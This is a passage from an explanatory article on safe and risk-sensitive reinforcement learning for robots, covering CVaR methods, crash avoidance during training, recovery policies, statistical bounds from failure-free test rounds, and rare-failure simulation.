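| Standard CVaR gradient | learns no reasonable policy | learns slowly | cautious, but learns slowly |
| Return Capping | high return, but takes the safe path only in some runs | high return, but often lands on the risky side | high return, but often enters the risky region |
| Mixture policy | not tested | slightly better than the standard gradient | faster than the standard gradient |
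| Quantile gradient | soon takes the safe path | lands almost always on the safe side | high return and cautious |

These results are impressive, but the theory behind them is incomplete. The new term equals CVaR, so its exact gradient is also zero on a flat tail. The improvement probably comes from how the network approximates the values. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* leaves open whether the updates for its new term converge to the best policy. The tests also differ from a robot's fall, because none of the three tasks has a single fatal loss as its main risk. In the maze, the flat tail consists of episodes in which the agent never reached the goal, and the risk is a random reward of varying size.

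### Crashes while learning on a real machine

Crashes in simulation do no damage, but a robot that learns on real hardware must avoid wrecking itself during training. Much of the danger early on is epistemic, meaning it comes from what the agent hasn't yet learned rather than from chance in the environment. *RACER* (Stachowicz and Levine, 2024) applied CVaR to both kinds of uncertainty while a one-tenth-scale car learned to drive fast on rough outdoor terrain.

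RACER trains several neural networks, each of which predicts a distribution of returns for an action. It averages these distributions and computes the CVaR of the average. Suppose nine of ten networks predict no chance of a crash and the tenth predicts a 50% chance. The average distribution has a 5% chance of a crash, so its CVaR at $\alpha=10\%$ is half the loss from a crash. If RACER averaged the ten networks' CVaRs instead, the result would be only a tenth of the loss from a crash. A high crash prediction from one network can therefore make the car avoid an action. The average distribution would have the same CVaR if all ten networks predicted a 5% chance, so the measure doesn't distinguish ignorance from known risk.

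The car also starts with a low speed limit. RACER raises the limit only as far as doing so improves the CVaR, and it trains the networks to be uncertain about actions beyond the limit. The table compares RACER with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm. The simulated results are averages over five training runs of 250,000 steps each.

| Task | Failures, standard | Failures, RACER | Final speed, standard | Final speed, RACER |
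|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real car | 4 | 2 | 2.92 m/s | 3.32 m/s |
| Simulated car, flat ground | 287 | 69 | 5.87 m/s | 6.81 m/s |
| Simulated car, bumpy ground | 363 | 100 | 4.23 m/s | 4.59 m/s |
| Simulated two-legged cheetah | 152 | 11 | 7.67 m/s | 9.61 m/s |

The real-car result is weak evidence on its own. If both methods were equally likely to crash, six crashes would still split at least this favourably for RACER 34% of the time. Stachowicz and Levine write that RACER cut failures by more than half, which is true of the simulations but not of the real car. RACER's crashes probably did less damage, since none happened above 2 m/s, compared with two of the standard method's.

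The simulations provide stronger evidence. On flat ground, failures rose from 69 to 122 without the special treatment of epistemic uncertainty and to 108 without the adaptive speed limit, so both parts helped. The car also ended up faster, perhaps because rare crashes distort the value estimates of an ordinary algorithm. But more caution wasn't always better. At a tail level of 10%, the car outperformed a risk-neutral one, but at 5% or below it became much slower.

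Stachowicz and Levine note that their method needs some actions known to be safe, such as driving slowly. Slowing down doesn't always make a flying robot safer. Stachowicz and Levine aim to make crashes rare enough for the car to learn well, but they don't promise to eliminate them.

### Resets, recovery policies and human help

When a robot falls during training, a person can pick it up. The fall then ends the episode but not the training, and the algorithm can learn from what led up to it. If the finished robot will work alone, the designer should still treat a fall during training as the end of all reward.

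A recovery policy takes over before a failure occurs. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses one while a robot arm learns to insert a USB plug, where too much force can break the plug. For each proposed action, a single network estimates the chance of a future violation and how much evidence supports that estimate. If the risk is too high or there is too little evidence, the recovery policy moves the arm to a safer position instead. Using a single network for both estimates is faster than running an ensemble, which matters when the arm has to react quickly.

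Shithil and Liu supplied the most dangerous part of the training data themselves, by steering the arm by remote control from near-failures back to safety. They trained the recovery policy on these recordings before the arm began to practise, so the robot never had to experiment close to a failure to learn how to recover. Across two simulated tasks and the real one, their method had 13.4% to 57.1% fewer unsafe events than an earlier recovery method. They give no formal guarantee, because both the risk estimate and the recovery policy come from limited data.

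*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (Wagener, Boots and Cheng, 2021) describes a way for an agent to learn to avoid failures without experiencing them. A backup policy takes over when the agent proposes an action that is riskier than the backup's own choice by more than a set margin. The method records the attempt as a transition to an absorbing state with a reward of −1, even though no failure occurred. An ordinary learning algorithm can then learn from these data to avoid such actions.

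The finished policy, running without the backup, provably has a failure probability at most $\varepsilon$ above the backup's, where $\varepsilon$ is the amount by which the learned policy falls short of the best one on the modified data. The agent may miss good policies that the backup would have interrupted. If such a policy triggers the backup with probability $P$, the loss of return is at most $2P/(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, the highest possible return is 100. The first term is 2 for $P=1\%$ but 20 for $P=10\%$, so an overcautious backup can substantially reduce the return.

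### What an agent with one life cannot find out

Without resets, a backup or prior knowledge, an agent can't learn which actions are fatal, because the only way to find out is to try them. Suppose a robot can stay in a room, for a return of 50, or go through a dark doorway. In one building the doorway leads to a stairwell, for a return of 0, and in another it leads to a better room, for a return of 100. Until the robot goes through, its observations are the same in both buildings, so its probability $q$ of going through must be the same too.

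On average, the robot gets $50q$ less than the best policy in the first building and $50(1-q)$ less in the second. At least one of these losses is 25 or more, whatever the robot does. More time doesn't help, because nothing the robot observes in the room reveals what is beyond the door.

Many theorems about learning avoid this problem by assuming that the agent can get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is final. Results that allow for fatal mistakes need other prior knowledge. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* that nobody can certify a policy as safe without some assumption about the unknown dynamics. The table shows what the designer must supply for each method discussed here.

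| Method | Needed before training | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stachowicz and Levine | a range of cautious actions | fewer crashes, no guarantee |
| Shithil and Liu | recorded failures and human recoveries | fewer unsafe events, no guarantee |
| Wagener and colleagues | a list of failure states, a backup policy that is safe from the start state, and estimates of how risky each action is | a finished policy nearly as safe as the backup |
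| Vignola and colleagues | a rough model, a limit on its error, and a policy that is safe under every model within that limit | every training episode respects the limit on expected cost, with high probability |

The theorem by Thomas and colleagues on failure penalties belongs in the same group because it requires predictions that always include the true next state.

Vignola and colleagues draw many random models of the robot's dynamics and accept only policies that are safe in all of them. Their proof requires at least one of the models to be close to the true dynamics. With $d$ state variables and a model error of at most $B$, measured in a norm that also penalises rapid variation, 95% confidence requires at least about $3e^{dB^2/2}$ models. For twelve state variables, that is about 1,200 models at $B=1$ but 79 billion at $B=2$. In practice, they found safe policies with far fewer models,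 but the proof doesn't cover those cases.

Their guarantee also applies to each episode separately, so the risk adds up over training as it does over nightly rounds. With a limit of 0.1% per episode, the chance of at least one failure in 1,000 training episodes could be as high as 63%. A designer with a single irreplaceable robot should set a limit for the whole of training and divide it among the episodes.

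### How many clean trials a claim needs

Suppose the finished robot completes $n$ test rounds without falling. If its failure probability is $p$ and the rounds are independent, the chance of this result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05,\qquad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If the robot completes 300 rounds without a fall, the designer can claim with 95% confidence that the chance of a fall per round is at most about 1%. To claim at most 0.1%, the designer needs $\ln 0.05/\ln 0.999=2{,}994.2$, or 2,995 whole rounds, without a fall. If the robot falls once in $n$ rounds, the bound becomes about $4.7/n$, and a 0.1% bound needs about 4,740 rounds. With two falls, it needs about 6,290.

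The inspection robot makes one round a night, so 2,995 rounds would take over eight years. Showing that its chance of falling in a year is below 1% would take 299 years without a fall, or three years with a fleet of 100 robots. To have a good chance of passing, the robot also has to be much safer than the test is meant to show. A robot with a failure probability of exactly 0.1% per round completes 2,995 rounds without a fall only 5% of the time. For a 90% chance of passing, its failure probability has to be about 0.0035%.

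The calculation assumes that all rounds are independent and resemble the robot's later work. If the designer tests ten rounds in each of 300 buildings, and the building alone determines whether the robot falls, the 3,000 rounds count as only 300 independent ones. Retraining after a fall produces a new policy, so the count has to start again. Testing many policies and reporting only a successful one is also misleading. If ten policies each have a failure probability of 0.1%, the chance that at least one passes the test is 40%.

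### What to report

Average return can hide failures. Suppose policy A gets a return of 100 on 98% of rounds and 0 on the rest, because it falls at the start. Policy B never falls and always gets 97. Their averages are 98 and 97, so A ranks higher even though it falls on one round in fifty. Similarly, in the moon lander results, Return Capping had only a slightly lower average return than the quantile gradient, although it landed on the risky side much more often.

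A test report should state the failure probability separately, along with the time horizon and an upper confidence bound. For example, if a robot falls twice in 5,000 half-hour rounds, the designer can report with 95% confidence that the failure probability is at most 0.13% per round. Falls during training need a separate count, because training may destroy several robots even if the finished policy never falls.

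The report should also give the severity of the failures. Two falls are far too few to estimate it, so the designer has to add simulated falls or tests on expendable robots.

The third figure is the average return on rounds without a failure, which measures how well the robot does its job when nothing goes wrong. It is misleading on its own because failures can remove the hardest rounds from the average. Suppose half of all rounds are easy, with a return of 100, and half are hard, with a return of 60. A robot that completes every round averages 80. A robot that falls on half of the hard rounds averages 86.7 on the rounds it completes, so it scores higher despite falling on a quarter of all rounds.

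### Simulating rare failures

A simulator can run thousands of rounds in an hour, but ordinary simulation is inefficient when failures are rare. Suppose the floor is wet on 0.1% of nights, and the robot falls on 20% of those nights and never on dry ones. It then falls on 0.02% of all nights, so 50,000 simulated rounds contain only about ten falls.

Importance sampling makes the dangerous condition more common and then corrects for it. If the tester makes the floor wet in half of 1,000 simulated rounds, the robot falls about 100 times. Each of these falls counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 of a fall, because wet floors are 500 times as common in the simulation as in reality. The estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.02%, with a standard error of about a tenth of that. Ordinary simulation would need over half a million rounds for the same precision.

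When a tester doesn't know which conditions are dangerous, the sampler that Greenberg and colleagues use for training can search for them. Because it can concentrate on one danger and overlook others, they draw 20% of each batch from the original conditions. They also keep every weight between 0.2 and 5 to stabilise training. A tester should not copy these limits, because they can distort the estimated failure probability. In the wet-floor example, the lower limit would raise the weight of each fall from 0.002 to 0.2 and the estimate from 0.02% to 2%.

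Splitting is another method, which suits failures that develop in stages. The tester first estimates how often the robot starts to tilt, then restarts many simulations from those moments to see how often it loses its balance, and restarts again from there to see how often it falls. If 5% of rounds lead to a tilt, 10% of tilts to a loss of balance and 4% of those to a fall, the failure probability is 0.05 × 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.02%. Each of the three stage probabilities is large enough to estimate with a few thousand runs.

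Both methods estimate how often the simulated robot fails. If real floors are wet on 1% of nights instead of the simulated 0.1%, the true failure probability is ten times the estimate, and more simulation won't reveal the error. A million simulated rounds without a failure give a bound of 0.0003% for the simulator, but that bound doesn't account for a loose cable that the simulator doesn't include.

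The designer can check the most important assumptions with a reasonable number of real trials. If the robot completes 299 rounds on a wet floor without falling, its chance of falling there is below 1%, with 95% confidence. If floors are wet on 0.1% of nights, wet floors then add at most 0.001% to the failure probability per round. The loose cable can cause a fall on a dry floor too, so the designer still needs ordinary rounds to look for failures that nobody thought to simulate.
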